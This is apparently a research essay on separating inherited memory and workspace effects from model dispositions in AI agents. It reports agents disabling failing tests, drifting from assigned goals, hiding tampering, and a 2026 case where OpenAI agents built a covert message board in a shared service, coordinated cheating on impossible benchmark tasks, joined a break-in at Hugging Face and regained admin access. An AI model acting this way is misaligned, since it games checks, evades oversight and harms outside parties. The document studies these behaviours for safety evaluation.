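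Goyal and Ray also use a ratio, the score with inherited memory divided by the score with the reader's own memory, after subtracting chance from both. The ratio is about 0.72 for Qwen and 1.26 for Llama. It too can become unstable when the reader does badly even with its own memory, so they compute it only if that score is at least 20 points above chance.

### Persona and memory in agents that share a model

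The experiments so far changed the model along with the history. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and swapped text between agents. Fifty agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, exchanged posts and messages on three simulated social platforms, with no assigned goal. Each had a fixed persona (a character description in its system prompt) and a memory it wrote itself. In one world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and, for their main tests, paired it with 20 ordinary agents.

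The persona is part of the harness, though it is easy to mistake for a model disposition because it makes an agent behave in a characteristic way. Every agent had the same weights, so the experiment compares the effects of text in two places and can't show how either effect compares with that of training.

The researchers saved each agent's state at regular checkpoints and made copies with either the memory or the persona swapped. They ran the copies through 40 tasks that yield 105 measures of personality and behavior, then calculated each copy's distance from the average ordinary agent, on a scale where 0 is that average and 1 is the farthest point the authoritarian agent reached.

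| Persona | Memory | Distance from the average ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary agent's | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian agent's | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues describe both transplants as moving the recipient about 60% of the way toward the source. By the normalized shift, with ordinary agents as the recipient's baseline, the memory transplant moves the recipient 59% of the way, or (0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187), and the persona transplant moves it 53%. The memory transplant had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was only 0.037 on the original scale, so neither kind of text clearly dominates.

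A distance doesn't show direction, so an agent could reach 0.6 by becoming unusual in a way unrelated to the source. The researchers also plotted the agents on the two main dimensions of the 105 measures, and the altered agents lie between the ordinary ones and the source. This makes it more likely that the altered agents moved toward the source.

All 20 pairs share one source, so the experiment has the same weakness as 100 reruns from one folder. It shows fairly well how different recipients respond to this one agent's memory and persona. An agent with a milder persona might leave a memory with much less influence, and the researchers say that variation between sources remains untested.

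The memory also reflects the persona, because an authoritarian agent chooses what to record and how to phrase it. An ordinary agent that inherits the memory may be responding to the recorded events or to the way the source described them.

### The transplants in a running world

Those tests took place outside the simulation. Alisch and colleagues also restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state, with two pairs of agents altered, to see whether a transplant would also change how an agent behaved among the others.

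In the first pair, the authoritarian agent had already fallen silent. An ordinary agent given the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history kept its own persona but took no action on any platform for 24 hours. When it continued with its own history, it took 49 actions. The authoritarian agent took 4 actions when given the ordinary agent's history, instead of none.

Silence alone would be weak evidence, since a faulty transplant could also cause it. But the silent agent kept waking up and writing out its thoughts, and all 45 of these texts were closer in wording to the source's than to those it wrote in the unaltered continuation.

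The second pair was two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. With Leonard's history, Jacquelynn's account sent 1,148 directed messages in a day, compared with 53 in the unaltered continuation. Of the 1,148 messages, 37% went to people Leonard had been in regular contact with. Leonard's former partner Mary stopped writing to his account and began writing to Jacquelynn's.

Leonard's account now had Jacquelynn's history, but it kept answering Mary because it still followed her posts. The platform keeps the list of accounts that an agent follows, and the swap did not change that list. A shared service can have the same effect in a coding project. If a message queue still delivers A's old alerts to the folder where B is working, swapping the notes has moved only part of A's history.

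For the second pair, the researchers also exchanged the personas alone. This moved each agent's activity level toward the other's about as much as exchanging the histories did. It had little effect on whether the agents preferred direct messages or public posts, with an average shift of 0.13, compared with 0.93 when the histories were exchanged. These averages cover at most two and four accounts, and one account's message rate shifted by 4.7, so only the larger contrasts deserve much weight.

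In the live test, the recipients got the source's conversation history as well as its memory file, so they were not fresh instances. The result therefore can't show that the memory alone would have silenced an agent or changed whom it wrote to.

### Inheriting an aim

A model can copy another's habits and keep its own goal. A shopping agent that picks up the habit of writing longer search queries is still trying to buy what the user asked for. The agents in the social simulation had no assigned goal to depart from, and the 40 tasks measured their personality and behavior. Neither experiment shows that a goal can pass from one agent to the next.

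Menon and colleagues did test an aim, using the simulated fund described earlier. The task comes from *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a 2025 technical report by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, who found that several models drifted from an assigned goal over long runs. The main cause appeared to be that the models continued patterns already in their context. Menon and colleagues therefore asked what a newer model would do with a context in which another model had already drifted.

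In the main version, the assigned goal is profit, the pressure is toward low-emission stocks, and no investment serves both. The researchers measure drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that fit the rival goal) / total budget

The score is 0 if all the money is invested in line with the goal and 1 if it is all invested in line with the rival goal. A fund with 80% in profitable stocks and 20% in low-emission ones scores 0.2.

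In the takeover test, each newer model continued GPT-4o-mini's drifted run for ten more steps under continued pressure, and the researchers repeated this ten times per model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini-2.5-Flash generally increased the drift. The versions of Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but often failed to return the fund to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned the fund to the right goal.

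In a second version, the source had a legitimate reason to buy low-emission stocks because the system prompt told it to minimize emissions for the first 16 or 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini played this first phase and ten more steps, and then a newer model took over with profit as the current goal. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. When it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did, and it was the only model that resisted inherited drift throughout.

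### An inherited aim or an inherited portfolio

The drift score measures what the fund holds, so a model starts with the source's score before it acts. In the second version, most of the newer models put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt instructs the model to use the whole budget. One would also expect this behavior from a model that has the right goal but is slow to sell the stocks it inherited.

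The effect of the prompt's wording supports that reading for at least one model. GPT-5-mini had trouble returning to the profit goal when the prompt didn't explicitly state that the budget included stocks already held, but recovered every time when it did. The best evidence that an aim passed from one model to another is therefore that Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model actively moved the fund further from its goal in the first takeover test.

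The payment team's marker has the same flaw. If the refund test is already disabled when a run begins, an agent that never thinks about the test will still meet the marker. The team could add a version of all four arms in which the test starts enabled, so that an agent has to act to disable it. A's note would then no longer match the code, which may confuse some agents, but a high rate of disabling the test would be much stronger evidence of an inherited aim.

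Results were weaker in a second environment, an emergency room where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Drift was the share of possible ordering mistakes that the queue contained. When the newer models took over GPT-4o-mini's drifted run, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift at the end. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Another possible reason is that re-sorting the queue corrects all earlier mistakes at once, whereas a fund manager has to sell each unwanted stock.

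A model's own history can also keep it pursuing an old goal. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, including the standard Gemini model that had continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. A model that drops its own old goal when told to may therefore still adopt another model's, so the two behaviors need separate tests.

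The researchers also could not predict inherited drift from how well a model obeys its system prompt. They asked the models for profit in the system prompt and for low emissions in the user message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, which always followed it, yet Qwen3-235B was among the most likely to inherit drift.

A repeat of the takeover test should include a run in which GPT-4o-mini did not drift. Without it, some of the effect could come from taking over any long transcript by another model. If the successor keeps to the profit goal after that run but abandons it after the drifted one, it must be responding to the drift. Several drifted runs would also be better than one, for the same reason that several workspaces are better than one snapshot.

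### A history can be enough without being necessary

The stakeholders' messages were enough to make GPT-4o-mini drift from its goal without inheriting a drifted history. Qwen3-235B kept to its goal under the same messages when it had its own history, but drifted once it had taken over GPT-4o-mini's. The drifted history, together with continued pressure, was therefore enough to make Qwen3-235B abandon its goal.

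The payment team's swap leaves the same gap. B disables the refund test in 10% of runs with its own notes and 40% with A's, so A's notes can cause the behavior in a model that seldom shows it otherwise. This doesn't establish that A needed the notes, which the team can only test by running A without them. A still disables the test in 20% of those runs. If that rate were 70%, the notes would be a record of A's tendency and not its cause.

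A fabricated history can also affect behavior. DeepSeek R1 hid tampering far more often when a note written by researchers attributed the tampering to a previous instance. A successful swap therefore gives little evidence about how the aim first arose, because a recipient can respond the same way to a text whether its author was pursuing an aim, following an order or invented by an experimenter.

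A failed swap does not prove that the history had no effect on its author. Even if B ignored A's notes completely, A might still be disabling the test because of them, for example if the notes triggered a tendency that only A has. GPT-5.1's recovery shows that a model can read a drifted history and return to its assigned goal, but it does not show that the history had any less effect on Qwen3-235B's behavior.

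## Starting from an empty workspace

To find out whether model A needed the notes, the payment team has to run A without them. The team has already done this once, keeping today's code but removing yesterday's notes, and A disabled the refund test in 20% of runs. That rate is useful for planning a cleanup. But it only describes behavior within a single run, and earlier agents wrote part of today's code, so the team can't use it to determine whether the aim would come back if the whole project started again.

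Suppose four agents worked on the payment code on successive days, each trying to get the full test suite to pass. Each made about 100 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or running a command), and yesterday's agent, the fourth, was the first to disable the refund test. To measure re-derivation over the whole project, the team restores the repository to its state before the first agent started. It then gives many fresh instances the same task and lets each make up to 400 tool calls, about as many as the original four made together. The workspace is empty in that it contains nothing an earlier agent wrote. It still contains the project's own code, including the refund test that an instance might disable.

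The team also has to record when the aim first appears, because the state of the test at the end of a run doesn't show this. The new marker is the first tool call that disables the test or tries to. Attempts should count because the harness may block them. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) treats the chance of an out-of-scope action as the chance that the agent attempts it multiplied by the chance that the environment lets it through. In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and completed it in 3, so the rate is 92% if an investigator counts attempts and 12% if they count completions.

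### A short test misses late appearances

The table shows invented results for 100 instances of model A.

| Tool calls | Runs still going at the start | Aim first appears | Agent finishes or gives up | Run crashes | Estimated share with the aim so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5% |
| 101–200 | 80 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 14% |
| 201–300 | 60 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 27% |
| 301–400 | 40 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 39% |

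The estimate for re-derivation is 5% after 100 calls and 39% after 400. A team that stopped every run after 100 calls would probably attribute the other 95% to the inherited files.

This is partly because the hazard, meaning the risk that the aim appears in a run that is still going, rises over time. The aim appears in 5% of the runs still going in the first interval and 25% of those still going in the last, perhaps because an agent tries to fix the refund test properly before it looks for a way around it.

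A short test also understates re-derivation when its chance per step is constant. Bouke compares two processes in which the unwanted outcome and successful completion are equally likely at every step. In the first, each outcome has a 10% chance per step, and the unwanted one occurs in 45% of runs within ten steps. In the second, each has a 1% chance, and the unwanted one occurs in only 9%. A ten-step test would make the second process look much safer, although it is only slower and both processes would eventually produce the unwanted outcome in half of runs.

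Running more short tests doesn't solve the problem. If a run of 100 calls has a 5% chance of showing the aim, four independent runs have a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% chance of showing it at least once. That is about half the chance for one run of 400 calls, because none of the short runs reaches the stage when the risk is high.

Models differ in when they are most likely to fail. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran a version of the marshmallow test 84,540 times. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one. About 6% of runs ended at the first step and about 18% by the last. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 tended to give in early, while Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a second period of high risk late in the run. A five-step test would therefore make Llama and Devstral in particular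 look more reliable than they are. The task is far from ordinary agent work, and most of these models are old, but the result is a good reason not to base a test's length on one model's pilot runs.

The team should also measure the length of every run in the same unit. If it gave every model four hours instead of 400 tool calls, a faster model would have more opportunities to disable the test. Bouke found 17 different units among 102 published evaluations of agents.

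### Runs that end before the aim appears

In the invented table, 65 runs never show the aim, for three different reasons. The 24 that reach the limit are the easiest to interpret. Statisticians call these runs censored, because the team knows the aim did not appear in 400 calls but not whether it would have appeared later.

The 11 crashed runs are also censored, but earlier. A run that crashed after 200 calls is evidence only about those 200 calls. Counting the crashed runs as runs without the aim would lower the estimate to 35%.

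The 30 runs in which the agent finished or gave up need different treatment, because their outcome is known. An agent that has fixed the refund test and ended its run will not disable it later. Finishing therefore competes with the aim, and an estimate has to allow for both. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, which Bouke recommends, does this one interval at a time. After the first 100 calls, 5% of runs have shown the aim and 10% have finished, which leaves 85%. In the next interval, the aim appears in 8 of the 80 runs that the team can still observe, or 10%, and 10% of 85% is 8.5 points. Adding these to the first 5 gives 13.5%, which the table rounds to 14%. (This takes the crashes to happen at the end of each interval.)

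If the team treated finished runs as censored, the better-known Kaplan–Meier method would give 49%. This estimates how often the aim would appear if no agent could finish or give up, assuming that the agents that stopped were as inclined to it as the others. It is the wrong figure for predicting what will happen in the real project, where agents can do both.

Both methods assume that a crash is unrelated to the aim. This would be false if agents often broke the build while trying to disable the test. The team can check how much this assumption matters by counting all 11 crashed runs first as lacking the aim and then as having it, which gives a range of 35% to 46%.

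Bouke adds that the limit has to be fixed in advance, because stopping runs that seem to be making no progress leaves a selected group. An agent that knows its limit may also take more shortcuts as the limit approaches, and the result would then not carry over to a longer run. Of the 102 published evaluations in Bouke's audit, 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing, and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget.

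### One long run or a new chain of runs

An instance that works for 400 calls keeps its own conversation, or at least a summary of it, whereas the original four agents each started fresh and knew about the others' work only from the files. To reproduce this, the team has to run a chain of four sessions. The first instance starts in the empty workspace and makes 100 calls, then a fresh instance continues from whatever it left, and so on.

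The two designs answer different questions. The long run tests whether the aim arises again in an agent without inherited files. The chain tests whether the whole pattern regrows: an instance forms the aim, writes it down, and a successor takes it up. Out of 40 chains, the refund test might end up disabled in 14, with a note about it in 10, and with a later instance acting on that note in 8. The aim would then have come back in 35% of the chains but the complete pattern in only 20%. (This distinction matters for the OpenAI incident, in which a message board came back.)

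Only the first appearance of the aim in each chain counts as re-derivation. If the second agent disables the test and the third keeps it disabled, the third may have read the second's note. Even the first appearance may depend on files, because an earlier instance in the chain could have recorded that the test fails on the build server without suggesting what to do. To measure this contribution, the team can run another set of chains, deleting the new notes after every session but keeping the code. If the aim appears as often in these chains as in those that keep their notes, the new notes make little difference to how it arises.

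Forty chains of four sessions count as 40 independent results, not 160. The setup also has to stay the same throughout. In *OpenLife* (2026), six long-running agents posted on the chat service Discord, and messages they sent when nobody had written to them in the previous 15 minutes grew to become the largest share. But the developers changed the conditions during the run, for example by introducing a basic income of $15 a day to keep the agents running, so we can't tell from the growth alone how much of it came from what the agents had accumulated.

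### Agents with no task at all

If the workspace is empty and the developer gives no task, whatever the agent pursues must come from the model and the harness. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each under these conditions. The system prompt included the line, "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agent could save and search memories and message a human operator, who replied but usually did not start a conversation. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent kept its full history between cycles, so a run was one continuous session rather than a series of fresh instances.

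Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups. In seven, the agent set itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 invented a variant of an ant-colony algorithm and wrote a simulation it had no way to run. In four, the agent experimented on itself. In one of these, Gemini incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. In the other seven, the agent philosophized about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
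|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the six models did the same kind of thing in every run. Randomly assigning the 18 labels to the models would give about 0.5 such models on average. So the behavior followed the model to a considerable extent, though the consistency may be somewhat inflated because Szeider used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which make repeated runs more alike, and defined the groups from the same 18 runs.

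The models also got ideas from the system prompt and the operator. The system prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it existed in cycles, which could easily lead a model to think about its own existence. When Claude Opus asked the operator about the "win condition" of their interaction, the operator replied that it was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the agent went on to reflect on finitude. The system prompt may well explain why so many runs turned to the agent's own nature, but since every model received the same one, it can't by itself explain why GPT-5 built things and Opus philosophized.

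No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities, tried to continue beyond the end of its session, or complained about its limits. This is weak evidence that such behavior is rare. Zero cases in 18 runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 15%, and zero cases in the three runs of any single model are compatible with a rate of up to 63%. Ten cycles may also have been too few for such behavior to appear.

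Szeider then gave all six models each of the 18 histories and asked them to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok 4 rated itself 1.0 on average with its own histories and 9.3 with Claude Sonnet 4's. A model's claims about itself from an empty start can therefore be a poor predictor of its claims after inheriting another model's history.

### Familiar tasks and missing notes

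In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, choose a task, carry it out and select what to save in a file. The next run started without the conversation but could read the file. The agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter and several programs for recognizing square numbers.

These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to the model's training data. They are very likely right, although they did not vary the training data or compare other models. If two instances in separate workspaces pursue an aim that many programmers would think of, such as writing a leap-year checker, that is therefore weak evidence of a hidden channel between them.

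The agent also repeated tasks when its notes were incomplete. If it didn't record that it had completed a task, or recorded the result without the task, it often chose the same task again in the next run. Its choices varied most when it saved the task, the action and the outcome together. So a missing note can cause a recurring behavior, and deleting the remaining notes would then make that behavior more frequent. The study is qualitative and doesn't report how often this happens.

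### A larger test in 2026

Szeider's March 2026 lecture slides, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, still report the original 18 runs. The closest thing to a replication with other models is *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), which tested ten models in a nearly empty sandbox and in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals. It used three open-ended prompts, including "Do what you want."

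The agents mostly looked around. They wrote a file or set themselves a task in 16.0% of open-ended runs in the sandbox and 18.7% in the folders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 11% in the sandbox to 32% in the folders, while the rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49% to 34%. The models still ranked similarly in both settings, with a correlation of 0.79.

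These results, from 75 sandbox runs per model at a temperature of 0.7, support Szeider's finding that behavior without a task depends heavily on the model. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025 and several are small, so the results are weaker evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

An investigator who removes too much from the workspace could also create the behavior under investigation. In the study, agents tested the limits of their environment, for example by reasoning about blocked software, in 0.87 turns per run in the sandbox and 0.34 in the folders. An agent with nothing to work on may turn to its surroundings. This is another reason for the payment team to keep the project's own code.

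### Dividing what remains

Suppose the refund test can't pass because of a rounding setting on the build server, which the agent has no permission to change. If model A disables the test in 39% of runs from an empty workspace (the rates are again invented), the inherited files cannot be the reason. The rate also depends on the impossible task, the developer who assigned it and the harness, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to a disposition of model A. To separate the effects of model, task and harness, the team changes one of them at a time.

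| Arm | Aim appears within 400 calls |
|---|---|
| Model A with the original task and system prompt | 39% |
| Model B instead of A | 8% |
| The server is repaired, so the test can pass | 6% |
| The request is for working refunds instead of a passing suite | 21% |
| The system prompt no longer includes "Nothing may hold up a release" | 25% |

The four drops add up to 96 points, but there are only 39 to remove. Because the causes overlap, the team can use the table to see which repairs work, but not to assign each cause a share of the 39 points. With 100 runs per arm, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the reworded request. It would need about 170 runs per arm to have the same chance of detecting the effect of the system prompt.

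Another model is a fair comparison only if it can do the work. Gemma-3-12B never wrote a file or set itself a task in Kozachek and Srivastava's sandbox, but the harness couldn't read its commands in more than half of its turns there. In the folders it used the commands correctly and still produced nothing, which is much better evidence of a tendency. The payment team should check that B gets as far as the failing refund test, and should try more than one alternative model, since a low rate might be specific to B.

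Whether the task is solvable can matter a great deal. From OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face incident, Bouke calculates that tasks no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as tasks some model had solved. Part of this difference may arise because agents presumably work longer on tasks they can't solve, which gives them more chances to post. Running solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task avoids comparing different tasks, but the solvable runs will still tend to end sooner, so the team should compare the hazards in each time interval as well as the final rates.

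Rewording the request tests whether the aim depends on a particular phrase, but the test also requires repeating the original wording. In one of Kozachek and Srivastava's scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a file or set itself a task in 53% of runs with the prompt "Do what you want," and in 80% and 100% of runs with two rewordings. When the researchers later repeated the original prompt with the same 15 random seeds, the rate was also 100%, so either something other than the wording had changed or chance had played an unusually large part.

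The system prompt can strongly affect behavior even when it doesn't mention the aim. In the marshmallow experiment, telling a model that it was a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of taking the reward at any given step by 8.65. Nachkov and colleagues' agent explored its folder only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files.

Other parts of the harness are also worth testing in separate arms, above all the agent's means of stopping. Suppose that at each tool call, A has a 1% chance of disabling the impossible refund test and a 4% chance of giving up and telling the developer. If each run continues until one of these happens, the aim appears in 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of runs. If the command for giving up is broken and the 1% stays the same, the aim appears in 98% of runs within 400 calls. Bouke describes a real failure of this kind,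 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, couldn't because of a configuration error, and tried to give up seven more times. Kozachek and Srivastava's harness had no command for asking a user anything, although the agent stated that it needed an instruction in 32% of open-ended runs in the folders.

According to Bouke, ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, tested such a change directly. Letting GPT-5 flag a task for a human lowered its cheating rate on one set of tasks from 54% to 9%. The option may have simply ended runs before the model cheated, or it may also have made the model less inclined to cheat while it was still working. Telling these apart would require knowing when the model cheated or stopped in each run, and the published rates don't include that.

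## A case from 2026: the OpenAI agents' message board that came back

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran a removal experiment on its own agents. The agents had turned a shared service into an unintended message board. OpenAI replaced the service after it broke down, and about a day after evaluations resumed, new agents had built another board. The board's return may mean that the tendency to build one lies in the model, but that depends on whether the old board was really gone and on what else had stayed the same.

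### The first board and its replacement

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a closed-off environment with its own files. Agents installed software through a shared package service, and many logged in with the same credentials. OpenAI reports that on May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to add their own.

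A run can reasonably be counted as showing this behavior if it writes something to a shared service for another agent to read. Agents had put files in the service since April 20, but the first known file meant for another agent to read is the note of May 12.

Heavy agent traffic brought the service down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials, and launched a rebuilt version the next day with tighter limits on what agents could request. The incident response leaders did not yet know that the agents had a message board, so they didn't design the rebuild to prevent another one.

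On July 7, OpenAI resumed its runs of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret string, the flag. According to METR, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, about 20 hours after the earliest run METR studied began, some agents were exchanging messages again by requesting web pages with invented names, which the package service then stored.

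At about 23:00, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started what became the main board. It wrote its messages as directory names, whereas the notes in May had been text files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used this board by July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI puts the first message on the rebuilt service at 16:01, seven hours before METR puts the first message on the main board. They may have counted different events, because METR found that PHASEONE10841 discovered it could create directories about seven hours before it used one to contact anyone. The 16:01 entry may be a test directory, which would not meet the marker.

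### What the rebuild erased

METR writes that OpenAI attested that the service was freshly initialized and all the old messages were erased. METR did not check this independently, and it saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Something from the first board could also have reached the agents of July 8 in other ways.

| What could have carried the board over | What happened to it | Could the agents of July 8 have used it? |
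|---|---|---|
| Messages on the old service | OpenAI says the switch erased them | No, if this is correct |
| The old service's storage | OpenAI preserved it when it took the service offline | Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that agents had access |
| A second package service, where agents had exchanged messages on June 17 | OpenAI does not say | Unknown |
| Material that agents had put on the public internet | The rebuild did not affect it | Possibly, since some agents reached the internet early on July 8 |
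| Agents that kept running through the rebuild | OpenAI does not say whether there were any | Possibly, since their context windows could still have held old messages |
| The model's weights | The rebuild did not affect them | Yes |

Rebuilding a service doesn't reset the agents that use it, so agents that kept running are easy to overlook. OpenAI's timeline lists three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service on July 6, a day before cyber evaluations resumed, but doesn't identify the runs that made them. The attempts may have come from ordinary training runs that had no information about the old board.

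The new agents may have been following old instructions even though they used directory names instead of text files. OpenAI had removed the shared credentials and restricted requests, so the old method may no longer have worked, and even an agent that had read about the first board might have had to find another way to post.

On July 19, agents running a different internal model found files that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. This is a much clearer case of inherited workspace state than the return of the message board, because OpenAI identified both the files and the agents that used them.

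### A rare tendency would be enough

The payment team wants to know how often one fresh instance disables the refund test, but the board's return shows only that at least one agent among tens of thousands started a new board. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a board in an empty service. With 20,000 agents, the chance of at least one new board is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. So a behavior can be very likely to return in a large group even if nearly every individual run lacks it.

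A small test could also mislead in the opposite direction. By the same figures, an investigator who ran 300 separate instances of this model would have a 97% chance of seeing no board, and might conclude that the first board had depended on inherited messages.

OpenAI also did not keep the old board running for a comparison group of agents, so nobody knows how much the rebuild delayed or reduced the messaging. Many agents took part, but they all shared one service, so their behavior is evidence from one workspace rather than from thousands of independent trials.

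The two separate starts on July 8 are more informative. METR says that PHASEONE10841 was unaware of the other board when it began its own, so the idea arose at least twice within hours. But both starts happened in the same service during runs of the same benchmark, so we can infer little from them about what the model would do elsewhere.

### Founding a board and joining one

METR's transcripts show which agents founded a board and which joined it. PHASEONE10841 first searched the package service for code or information that might help with its task. It noticed that it could create directories and that other agents were using the same service. It reasoned that "other agents may solve same or related tasks" and posted a request for ideas only after concluding, hours later, that the bug it was supposed to exploit could never reveal the flag.

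Nothing in this account involves an old message, which is probably the best available evidence that the main board was re-derived. But the service did contain other possible influences. PHASEONE10841 began its messages with "zz", and METR suggests that it may have got the idea from a repository called "zzhacked", which it saw when it first found the directory listing. METR doesn't say who created that repository.

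Joining the message board took much less effort. Agents that looked through the package service for a way to cheat found a list of directory names, some of which were messages. The messages began with "zz", which put them at the top because the agents' usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. One agent reacted to finding the board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

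For these agents, the board was an inherited file. If PHASEONE10841 and the other founders had never posted, most of the 1,200 might have finished their runs without contacting anyone. The 1,200 are evidence of a tendency to join a board, which a model could have without ever starting one, so it would be a mistake to count them all as evidence of a tendency to found boards.

The strength of that second tendency remains unclear. OpenAI selected most of METR's transcripts by searching for the board's location, so agents that never came across the board are missing. Calculating a joining rate would require counting all the agents that saw the messages, including those that ignored them.

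The messages' effect probably also depended on the model reading them. The first request read, in full, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", and METR was surprised by how easily agents understood such fragments. METR suggests that the agents shared enough context because they were the same or similar models with similar tasks. A different model might have mistaken the same directory names for clutter.

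About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself. The new agent had much more budget left, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer thanked it, dropped a line of investigation that the file listed as complete, and went on to assign work to hundreds of agents. The task was impossible, so even without the file, the newcomer might well have looked for a way to cheat. But it clearly dropped that line of investigation because of what it had read.

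METR could sometimes tell copying from reinvention, even for small habits. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox directory, which nobody used. Five hours later, another agent created an inbox because the main list had grown too long, and described this in its reasoning as a new convention. METR believes it had the idea independently. Later, a third agent looked at somebody else's inbox and wrote that it would use "this new convention". Without the agents' reasoning, an investigator would have seen only three similar directories and might have assumed that each agent had copied the one before.

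Most, but not all, of the agents that joined the board also joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 25 cited an assignment or a division of labor, while 97 wanted information about how ExploitGym would score them. METR did not check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, the board influenced agents mostly by showing them an opportunity that suited an aim they already had.

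### How a deleted board could survive in the weights

OpenAI says the research agents that found the new way to post on July 8 "had been trained during the window" when the first board existed. The board could therefore have come back even if no file from the first one survived.

The research model's training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose an agent lacks a file, asks for it on the board, receives it from another agent and completes its task. Training rewards the whole run, so asking other agents for help becomes a little more likely in future runs. After enough of these updates, the model may ask for help even on an empty board, because deleting the messages doesn't remove what the model learned from using them.

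On July 8, such a tendency would have counted as a disposition, even though workspace state would have helped put it in the weights. A rerun with an empty workspace can show that the model now has the tendency, but not whether the model would have acquired it without the first board.

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of agents from past training runs and found rare cases of them using improvised channels even when their official collaboration tool was switched off. Often an agent had written a note for itself or to test a system, and other agents had found it and inferred that they weren't the only ones there. OpenAI says training reinforced this behavior and "likely made the idea" of using the package service as a message board more evident.

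The published measurements only partly support this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, and only the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If rewards had mainly taught the agents to contact one another, the overall rate would probably have risen too. Perhaps the agents instead learned to make better use of contacts they would have made anyway. OpenAI does not report a comparison with a model trained without such a channel.

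The behavior may also have an earlier source in training. OpenAI believes that the improvised messages began as a generalization from the official collaboration tool, which taught models that working with other agents is useful. The agent that wrote the note on May 12 can't have learned from a board that didn't exist yet, so some tendency of this kind must have come first. The board may have strengthened that tendency or only given agents a place to act on it.

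In spring, 22 days passed between the first file and the first message, compared with about 20 hours when the board was founded again in July. The difference is hard to interpret. Training could explain it, but the July runs also involved a benchmark full of impossible tasks and very large budgets.

If training did preserve the behavior, the fix has to cover both the weights and the training environment. Giving each training run a private package service would stop the grader from rewarding messages between runs. OpenAI has since stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, which also keeps the tendency from passing to those successors.

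### What the tasks and the harness contributed

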